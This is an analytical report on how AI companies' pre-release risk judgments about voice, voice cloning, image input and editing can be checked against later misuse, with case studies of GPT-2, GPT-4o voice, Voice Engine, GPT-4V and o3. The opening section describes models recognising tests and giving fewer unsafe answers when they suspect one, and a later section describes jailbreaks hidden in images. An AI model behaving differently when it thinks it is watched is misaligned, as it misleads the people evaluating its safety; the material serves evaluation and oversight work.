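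For an extension, the danger is that a model may recognise tests more easily in one form than in the other. A synthetic voice reading out a typed sentence doesn't sound much like a real caller. Imagine a model that gives unsafe answers to 5% of typed requests and 7% of spoken ones when it suspects nothing, but to only 1% of either when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the typed tests and nine tenths of the spoken ones, the company will measure

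typed: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.0%

spoken: 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.6%

The voice would look almost twice as safe as text, although real users would get more unsafe answers from it. Using more prompts would only make the company more confident in the wrong result.

The company can make its tests more realistic, for example by using recordings of real callers who have agreed to it. It can also repeat the typed and spoken tests with a line like peralice's. If the line changes the results a lot, the original scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. Unchanged results are reassuring only if the model did not already identify the conversation as a possible test. For a model that does so in 96% of runs, the line adds almost no new information.

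## Checking a judgment against later misuse

Because a model may recognise tests, a company has good reason to check its judgment after release against what people did with the extension. To be checked this way, the judgment needs to be more specific than "it will probably be fine".

### Four questions and three verdicts

Anyone looking back at a judgment can ask four questions:

1. What exactly did the company judge? The answer should name the extension, the kind of harm, the baseline and the conditions of release. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4o's voice left out telephone fraud, for example, so even a wave of it would not count against the conclusion.
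2. What evidence did the company rely on? A lucky guess gives less reason to trust the company's next judgment than a large, well-designed test does.
3. What later finding would count against the judgment? The company should write this down before release, because afterwards it can explain away almost anything.
4. What did people find, and where did they look?

The answers lead to one of three verdicts:

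- **Borne out:** People looked where the contrary finding would probably have appeared, and it wasn't there.
- **Contradicted:** They found it.
- **Not testable:** The finding could easily have escaped everyone, the judgment was too vague to conflict with anything, or the conditions it described never came about.

A single bad outcome doesn't contradict a judgment that allowed for one. If a company estimates a 5% chance of serious misuse for each of 20 extensions, it should expect about one of them to be seriously misused.

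### Why reports of misuse can mislead

A user whom one model refuses can still cause harm with another company's product. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. This is evidence against the claim that a refusal stops such campaigns. It only weakly supports the claim that ChatGPT would have added little, because the campaign drew little attention and a better plan might have reached more people. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on one site had 108 views.

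A safeguard can also remove the evidence that would show whether the judgment behind it was right. In 2025, several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices developing biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If no novice builds such a weapon, either the models were never that helpful or the safeguards worked. Counting blocked requests shows how many people tried, but not how many would have succeeded. A company learns more from a controlled trial without the safeguard, or from misuse of a similar model with weaker safeguards.

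Many victims never come forward, sometimes because the criminals deter them. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams. The group used ChatGPT to write fake confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. OpenAI's main evidence of the losses was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify.

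How much silence proves depends on how likely each case is to become public. If *N* cases occur, each with an independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − *d*)ᴺ

With 20 cases and a 5% chance for each, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 50% chance for each, it is about one in a million. An assessor therefore needs at least a rough idea of *d* before calling a judgment confirmed.

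Even a large number of known cases is hard to interpret without a denominator, such as the total number of users or calls. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that people used its models to detect scams three times more often than to create them. That ratio would be the same for 3,000 checks and 1,000 scams as for three million checks and one million scams. It also doesn't show whether the models prevented more harm than they caused, since a scammer can send one message to thousands of people while a check usually protects one. If reports of misuse double after an extension while use grows fourfold, the rate of reported misuse halves, but twice as many people may have been harmed.

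The amount of publicity misuse gets is a poor guide to how many cases there are. OpenAI's threat report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers just two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Neither appeared to gain much genuine engagement. OpenAI published them because they revealed the operators' intentions, which is a fair reason but doesn't show how common such campaigns are.

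### Silence after a restricted release

Suppose a company gives its voice-copying feature to 1,000 approved customers for three months and finds no misuse. If each customer had a 0.3% chance of misusing it, the chance that none of them would is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even if the company would have noticed every case, it can rule out only misuse rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it then opens the feature to a million people, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 people misusing it.

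That calculation favors the company too much because it assumes that the approved customers resemble the public. The company chose customers who seemed trustworthy, those customers know they are being watched, and three months may be too short for criminals to build a business around a new tool. The trial can support the judgment that the feature is safe with approved customers, but not that it is safe with everyone.

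*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that a wider range of uses comes to light. This could also reassure testers who fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. Early testing could still miss how fraudsters would use the model, because the third party would be unlikely to admit them.

### New abilities or faster versions of old ones

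Much of the public evidence on misuse comes from OpenAI's threat reports, Google's AI Threat Tracker, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

OpenAI has mostly seen people use AI to do familiar things more efficiently. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working, and that it had no evidence its models gave them novel offensive capabilities. Its February 2026 report concluded that AI-generated content did not by itself determine how far a campaign spread. Posts from the same batch got anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

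A Russian operation in Latin America fits the same pattern. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far influence campaigns spread, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. They also used it to forge leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But much of the material from their fake research centre was original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

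Google's conclusions changed much more during 2026, but not steadily in one direction. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware. Three months later, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again emphasised productivity, in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale application". *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* also reported the first case Google had found of a criminal group using an attack that Google believed AI had helped to develop, against a previously unknown software flaw. The group planned to use the attack widely, and Google thought that its discovery "may have prevented" this.

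In September, Google described a criminal who used several cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, as CyberInsider reported. In November, under a headline that included the phrase "a significant threshold", Google wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that autonomous attacks "remain limited". In the research the report drew on, AI agents lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors without human help. By September, Google was reporting that attackers had agents that could troubleshoot their own failures. A company that judged computer control acceptable in the spring because models could not finish a long attack would now have to reconsider.

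Editors of the AI Incident Database group press reports of the same event under one entry, which helps to separate the number of incidents from the amount of coverage. They don't judge whether AI made an attack possible.

| Source | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threat reports | Prompts and answers in accounts it has caught, and matching posts online | Other companies' models, accounts it hasn't caught, and most victims' losses |
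| Google's AI Threat Tracker | Break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigates, groups it tracks, and misuse of its Gemini models | Break-ins that nobody notices or that other firms handle |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Published research and incidents from across the field | Unpublished cases and anything after it went to press |
| AI Incident Database | Cases that somebody has made public | Cases that nobody publicised, and the number of harmless uses |

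None of them sees much of what people do with downloaded models on their own computers. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and modify such models without the developer's oversight. OpenAI learned that the Chinese operators were using DeepSeek and Qwen only because one operator pasted status reports into ChatGPT.

The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have interests in what gets published. One of the campaigns in OpenAI's June report was linked to accounts that attacked OpenAI. Google sells protection against the attacks it describes, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) advertised that protection alongside the November findings. These interests may have influenced the selection, but they aren't a reason to disbelieve the cases.

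Whether AI gives attackers a new ability depends partly on the attacker, since help that only saves a skilled group time can make an attack possible for an amateur. Google has warned that AI gives attackers with fewer resources the reach of nation-states (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Those attackers would gain a new ability even if they used only known techniques.

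Reports up to late 2026 on influence campaigns and fraud mostly describe old methods that have become faster and cheaper. For cyberattacks, Google's evidence since May suggests that AI adds more than speed. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's researchers now assume every attacker uses AI in some way. An assessor therefore now learns little from finding AI in an attack, and has to ask what the attacker could have done without it.

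### GPT-2, the earliest public case

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes a staged release of four versions of increasing size. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

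*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) records complaints from many academic researchers that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, praised the gradual approach but doubted that it needed "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field had no precedents for handling such research and would have to create them.

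GPT-2 was a new model, but each later stage of its release raised the same problem as extending an existing capability, because OpenAI had to judge how much more harm the next larger version would allow.

In February, OpenAI considered the full model too risky to release at once, but in November it considered the risk of releasing it acceptable.

**The evidence.** In February, OpenAI had the model's output and its own reasoning about misuse. By November, it also had nine months of monitoring and the results of work with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten:

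| Size of model | Credibility | Increase over previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

OpenAI said that the small size of the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. But small steps had again added up, to an increase of 0.84 over the version from May.

In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 could change its release plan. That is better than most companies manage, but OpenAI didn't say how serious a finding would have to be. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners, then showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI still went ahead with the November release, and because it had set no threshold, nobody can show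 that it broke its own rule.

OpenAI divided possible attackers into low-skilled people, people with moderate skills and resources, and advanced groups such as those working for states. It monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but no direct misuse. It attributed the talk to media attention, and by May the talk had faded. Counting those posts in February would have measured press coverage more than danger. Advanced groups don't usually discuss their plans on public forums, so OpenAI could learn almost nothing about them from this monitoring.

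When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. But it had withheld that version until then, so its report covered only the misuse of smaller, less convincing versions.

Looking for GPT-2's text directly would not have settled the matter either. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and 100 posts in 100,000 come from GPT-2. It would flag 95 posts by GPT-2 and 4,995 posts by people, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's.

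The later record leads to a separate verdict on each judgment, and on a prediction that OpenAI made in November 2019:

| Judgment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full model was too risky to release in February 2019 | Not testable | OpenAI withheld it, so nobody saw what an immediate release would have done |
| The risk of releasing the full model in November 2019 was acceptable | Not testable | The monitoring covered smaller versions and missed the most capable attackers, and other developers had already released larger models |
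| Text generators were more likely to be misused if they became more reliable and coherent | Borne out | By 2026, criminals and states were using much better models for the purposes OpenAI had feared |

The first verdict means that the lack of known misuse doesn't prove either that OpenAI's caution in 2019 was unnecessary, as its critics argued, or that it worked.

The prediction has been right about the kinds of misuse, since OpenAI's recent reports describe fake lawyers, fake romantic partners and comments produced in bulk. It is harder to say how much more common such misuse has become. In 2019, OpenAI could only watch public forums for signs of how people were using a model they had downloaded. It now runs its main models on its own computers and can examine what suspicious users type, so some of the increase in known cases comes from better monitoring.

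## Voice and real-time conversation

In August 2024, OpenAI published a judgment about the extension to voice in GPT-4o that was more specific than anything it had said about GPT-2. There are now more than two years of later evidence with which to assess that judgment.

### What OpenAI concluded about GPT-4o

GPT-4o processes text, sound and images in a single neural network. According to OpenAI, it took 320 milliseconds on average to answer speech, about as long as people take to answer each other.

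OpenAI concluded that this voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks", which referred to the four categories its framework tracked at the time: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without human help. Each category was scored low, medium, high or critical. Low meant the risk was not yet a significant problem, and OpenAI could release a model only if every score was medium or lower with safeguards in place. GPT-4o scored low in three categories and just reached medium in persuasion.

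Persuasion was also the only category OpenAI tested in speech; it tested the other three in text. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 practice hacking tasks and solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running unaided.

For those three categories, the conclusion about voice therefore depends on the argument that a model too weak to do something in writing can't do it by speaking either. That argument is convincing for finding a flaw in a program, but less so for attacks that begin with a conversation, such as a call to a company's help desk from someone posing as an employee. The practice break-ins involved web applications, cryptography and other technical targets, but not the people who control access to them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI mentions deceiving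 people as a possible part of a cyberattack, but only under long-range autonomy, which it studies without a capability threshold.

### The study of spoken persuasion

For the persuasion test, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the voice was either GPT-4o's or a human's. OpenAI measured how much their hypothetical party preferences had changed afterward, and again a week later.

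| What participants heard | Effect on opinion at once | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI followed good practice by registering its thresholds before the study, and the voice fell into the "low" band.

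But comparing an AI with one human speaker leaves out how many conversations the AI can hold. If each AI conversation has 65% of the effect of a human one, a campaign needs about 1.5 times as many conversations (1/0.65) to move opinion as far. It can add those mostly by paying to run more copies of the model, whereas recruiting 50% more volunteers is hard.

After a week, the conversations with GPT-4o retained about 14% of their initial effect and those with humans about 20%, and effects that small are hard to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. This fading is reassuring if the concern is lasting changes of mind. It is less reassuring for elections, because a campaign that phones people the evening before they vote needs the effect to last only until the next day.

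The study also can't show what speech adds to text, which was the subject of OpenAI's conclusion. In the text study, GPT-4o wrote articles and chatted about subjects such as abortion and immigration, and OpenAI compared the results with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the writers in three of 12 comparisons. The voice study measured a different kind of opinion and used a different human baseline. The ratings of "medium" for text and "low" for voice therefore don't show that GPT-4o is less persuasive when it speaks. To test that, OpenAI would have had to present the same arguments to one group in writing and to another aloud. Some of its outside testers suspected that false claims would be more persuasive aloud, especially if the model spoke with emotion.

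### The safeguards, the delay and the open question

OpenAI limited GPT-4o to a few preset voices made with actors. It trained the model to use them, and added a classifier that monitors the audio as the model speaks and stops the output if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, but when failures are rare, a perfect catch rate is strong evidence only if the test is large. About 4% of the classifier's alarms in English were false, and 5% in other languages.

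OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, which raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. It ran its existing text filter on transcripts of what both the user and the model said, so that the filter would cover spoken requests as well as typed ones. GPT-4o refused spoken requests almost as reliably as typed ones.

The preset voices make it hard to use GPT-4o to imitate a grandson's voice on a call, but they protect much less against someone who poses as a bank clerk, because the victim doesn't know what the clerk should sound like.

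OpenAI demonstrated the voice in May 2024 but first released GPT-4o with text output only. Outside testers worked on the model until late June, and OpenAI published its judgment in the system card on 8 August, when the new voice mode was in a limited trial. The card came out about three months after people began using GPT-4o for text, but before most future users of the voice got access. Two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, did their assessments after the text release. OpenAI notes that the outside assessments focused on text and images, so the card includes no outside organisation's test of OpenAI's conclusion about speech.

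OpenAI released GPT-4o without resolving the risk of emotional reliance, which it said it would study further. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought that a human-sounding voice might strengthen such attachments and lead people to trust the model too much, though it also saw a possible benefit for lonely people.

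### Two approaches to voice cloning

Copying a particular person's voice is a different extension from holding a conversation, and OpenAI handled it more cautiously. In late 2022 it developed Voice Engine, the synthesiser that later read its typed tests aloud to GPT-4o. Voice Engine can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company gave people access to it in stages:

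- In September 2023, Voice Engine let ChatGPT speak in a few voices based on professional actors.
- In November 2023, outside developers could use it to read text aloud in six preset voices.
- Late in 2023, a small group of partners began to create custom voices with it. OpenAI made this public in March 2024.

The software developer Willison (2024) was surprised to learn that each of OpenAI's six preset voices came from only 15 seconds of an actor's speech. The model that read blog posts aloud could therefore have copied almost anyone's voice, but OpenAI prevented this by not letting users supply their own recordings.

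According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), partners using Voice Engine needed the original speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let individual users create voices of their own. OpenAI watermarked the recordings so that it could trace them, and monitored how partners used the model. It chose not to release Voice Engine widely, and said that any wide release should include a check that the speaker has knowingly agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices the service will not copy. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

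Because of this caution, few of the patients who could have benefited from Voice Engine had access to the preview. Doctors in Rhode Island used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project.

Other companies sold cloning to anyone. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six services. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four services let the testers clone a colleague's voice from existing audio after ticking a box or making a similar declaration that they had the right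 to do so. Descript asked for a recording of a spoken consent statement, but the testers found this easy to get round. Resemble AI also had somewhat better protection than the four, but it was fallible too.

The test showed that a ticked box does not keep impostors out, since a fraudster can tick it as easily as an honest customer. The Descript result also matters when choosing a baseline, because a rival's consent check counts as an obstacle only if it works. A company therefore needs to try the check before relying on it.

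### What could have proved the judgments wrong

An assessor in 2024 could have written down a contrary finding for each of the main judgments:

| Judgment | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's voice adds no meaningful risk of catastrophe | A catastrophic attack in which speech achieved something that text could not |
| GPT-4o's safeguards make unauthorised imitation a minimal risk | Fraudsters who get GPT-4o to speak in a real person's voice |
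| Voice cloning carries serious risks | Years of open sale with hardly any fraud or impersonation |
| Speech may make users more reliant than text does | A trial in which people who speak to a chatbot become no more reliant than people who type |
| GPT-4o's voice poses a low risk of persuasion | Later tests in which it persuades people better than a human does |

An assessor can't use later events to test the judgment about catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe involving GPT-4o was one in 10,000 each year without the voice, and the voice doubled it. The chance of two years without a catastrophe would fall only from 99.98% to 99.96%, so the absence of one is almost no evidence either way. The argument for the judgment is still strong in biology, but in cybersecurity, criminals have found a use for fake voices that OpenAI's tests did not cover.

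### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles victims' reports of online crime, includes 22,364 complaints that mention AI. Those victims reported losing $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) points out that no earlier edition gave figures for AI. The figures therefore can't show whether the problem grew after GPT-4o or any other release.

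The FBI attributes $632 million of the losses to investment scams, in which it says criminals use AI to produce thousands of different conversations and fake celebrity endorsements. It attributes just over $5 million to distress scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble.

The FBI doesn't separate voice cloning from models that hold conversations, although the two help criminals in different ways. A distress scam depends on a familiar voice. Someone who pretends to be from a computer company or the government can use any voice but has to answer questions, which takes a human caller or a conversational model. Victims lost $2.1 billion to fake technical support in 2025 and $798 million to people impersonating the government. Victims linked AI to less than 1% of the losses in either category. Criminals may still use human callers, or victims may be unable to tell a good synthetic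 voice from a human one. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved, and the same may be true of victims of telephone scams. If criminals do switch to conversational models, they can make far more money from these two crimes than from distress calls, and restricting a model to preset voices will not stop them.

The best-known misuse of a copied voice did not require real-time conversation. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues. The police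 believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, so this case is doubtful evidence of live impersonation.

Job interviews provide clearer examples. The FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, sometimes with what may be AI. Their lips don't quite match the words, or a cough is audible but not visible. Victims reported losses of almost $13 million from employment scams involving AI, but the applicants generally seem to want access to the employer's private computer network more than money. A false voice can therefore be the first step of a cyberattack, a step that a model's score on technical break-ins doesn't measure.

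OpenAI was right to warn that voice cloning carries serious risks. Within a few years of the technology going on open sale, criminals had used copied voices to scam families, and a political operative had used one to deceive voters. Known losses from distress scams are small compared with those from other fraud, but they include only the losses that victims recognised and reported.

There is no way to test whether withholding Voice Engine prevented any harm, for the same reason as with GPT-2. Withholding the tool probably did little to stop determined fraudsters, who could copy a voice elsewhere by ticking a box. The FBI's figures can't be used to test the judgment about GPT-4o's safeguards either, because they don't show which tool a criminal used.

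### The trial of text against voice

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed up the question of emotional reliance in a joint study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. Participants were asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the 11 researchers worked at OpenAI.

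The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. Their main analysis compared people who had started from similar scores and spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot:

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes a day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
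| Emotional dependence, compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Loneliness, compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

On all three measures, the people who spoke to GPT-4o did slightly better than those who typed. The differences are statistically significant but tiny, on scales of one to four or one to five. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing may have encouraged people to confide more because it is more private, especially in public places. Participants who typed did reveal more about themselves, and GPT-4o's replies to them also contained more self-disclosure.

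The adjustment for time matters a great deal. People with the neutral voice used the chatbot for 28% longer each day than people with text, and those with the engaging voice used it for 42% longer. If people talk for longer because the chatbot has a voice, the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect from the comparison. The result shows that a minute of speech creates no more dependence than a minute of typing, but a company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know how dependent people become when they use it as much as they like.

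That difference would matter most for heavy users. In all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The advantages of voice also shrank as use increased. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those who typed.

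OpenAI's instructions made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging voice warmer, in both what they said and how they said it, while the text version kept its usual manner. According to a program that graded the replies, the engaging voice ignored signs of discomfort or a need for space in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The researchers think this was partly because the voice cut in before people had finished speaking.

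The trial contradicts the idea that, for ordinary users over four weeks, speaking creates more reliance than typing for the same length of time. It could easily have missed rare, serious harm. If the voice severely harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 52% chance that the trial's two voice groups, with about 650 people in total, included no such person. The average participant was also close to the bottom of the dependence scale after the first week, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night, and people have come to harm in very long typed conversations as well.

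### Persuasion leaves the framework

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and stopped testing for it before release. Its recent models had already reached "medium" in the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures meant to replace the tests: rules for how its models should behave, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher who also worked on the trial of text and voice, told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks.

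*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported several critics' objections to the decision to drop persuasion from the framework. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other research organisations, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who had questioned the fanfare around GPT-2's staged release, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would drop risks just as their models began to approach them. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the areas it only researches.

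An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn for anonymity, defended the change. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a biological attack, so terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. OpenAI's own work on GPT-4o answers part of that defence, because the company set thresholds in advance, tested thousands of people and got a clear result. But it had no way to estimate the harm from a 6% shift in opinion. AI persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

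The removal left OpenAI without its only spoken test, so the company could now say that any new voice did not increase Preparedness risks. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in a separate framework, but that framework does not fully close the gap because it relies more on monitoring after release.

Larger persuasion experiments have appeared since, mostly in text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate. If such training had made GPT-4o's spoken conversations 51% more persuasive, their effect would have risen from 65% to about 98% of a human's.

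That figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether gains in text carry over to speech. We therefore can't test OpenAI's "low" rating for GPT-4o's voice on this evidence. The rating is also a poor guide to newer voices, which run on much stronger models. To find out whether its voice is more persuasive than its text, a company would have to repeat OpenAI's experiment and include a group that reads the same arguments.

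## Image input, image editing and video

OpenAI assessed the risks of image input almost a year before it published its conclusion about GPT-4o's voice. Reading photographs, editing them and generating videos are separate extensions with different risks. A model that reads photographs can help a stalker work out where a stranger lives. An image editor can create a fake nude image of that person, and a video generator can show them doing something they never did.

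### Reading photographs

In September 2023, OpenAI gave the public access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) that image input "does not meaningfully alter" what the model can do in areas such as weapons development and self-replication. It therefore carried over its assessment of these gravest risks from GPT-4 and concentrated on other harms.

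OpenAI trained GPT-4V not to name people in photographs. The model refused more than 98% of such requests, and OpenAI reduced its accuracy at naming people to zero so that someone who kept asking would not get the right name. This made the model less useful to blind people who tested it in an app that described their surroundings, because they wanted to know about the faces of people they met. OpenAI was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone.

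GPT-4V could usually locate a photograph no more precisely than the city. OpenAI thought this made it less likely that someone could find a person's exact location using the model alone. OpenAI's list of requests about people that GPT-4V should refuse covers identity, sensitive traits such as race, and unfounded guesses about character, but not location.

GPT-4V could interpret some specialised scientific diagrams, but it merged neighbouring labels and failed to recognise fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their molecules. OpenAI concluded that it was too unreliable for dangerous tasks.

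OpenAI therefore based its judgment about faces on a safeguard, and its judgments about places and molecules on the model's poor performance. A judgment based on poor performance becomes outdated when the model gets better at interpreting images, whereas a trained refusal can still work.

OpenAI tested more systematically whether requests hidden in pictures could get past GPT-4V's safeguards. It put known text jailbreaks into screenshots and replaced words in harmful requests with images, such as a knife for "kill". It then trained GPT-4V on similar examples and added a program that reads any text in a picture and passes it to the existing filter. After the training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. With the added filtering, it refused every request in a set of screenshots.

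In August 2024, OpenAI reported in a footnote about GPT-4o's text and vision that "No incremental risks were found" beyond those described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. Its outside testers had looked at both identifying people and working out where photographs were taken. The baseline was OpenAI's earlier models, so the finding doesn't show whether the risk those models already posed was acceptable.

The judgment about location was out of date by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it. Within days, users showed that it could often identify the city, and sometimes the restaurant, from an ordinary snapshot. People tend to post their successes, so these examples don't give an accuracy rate, but they showed that OpenAI could no longer assume the model would identify nothing more precise than the city. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's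 safety report on o3 did not address this ability. OpenAI replied that the ability could help in emergencies, that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and that it monitored for abuse.

The judgment was reasonable for GPT-4V, and OpenAI had foreseen the risk. OpenAI's mistake was to improve the model without publicly revisiting a judgment that depended on the model's weakness. It could have written in 2023 that the judgment would no longer apply once a model could reliably locate a photograph within a city. The European Code now calls for companies to state such conditions.

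It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done about o3. Refusing every question about location would also stop a journalist from checking where a war photograph was taken. Skilled people could already locate many photographs, so the model mainly makes this faster and lets unskilled people do it. Nobody can test whether it has helped stalkers, because a stalker has little reason to reveal how he found a house.

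The judgment about scientific images also expired, since o3 outscored most expert virologists on a test that includes images.

### OpenAI's safeguards for image editing

In March 2025, OpenAI enabled GPT-4o to generate pictures and alter ones that users upload. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the new risks with those of DALL·E, the company's earlier image generators. OpenAI identified three main differences: GPT-4o could transform an uploaded picture, make the result look like a photograph, and follow detailed instructions. It warned that, without safety controls, the model could alter photographs in ways that harmed the people in them.

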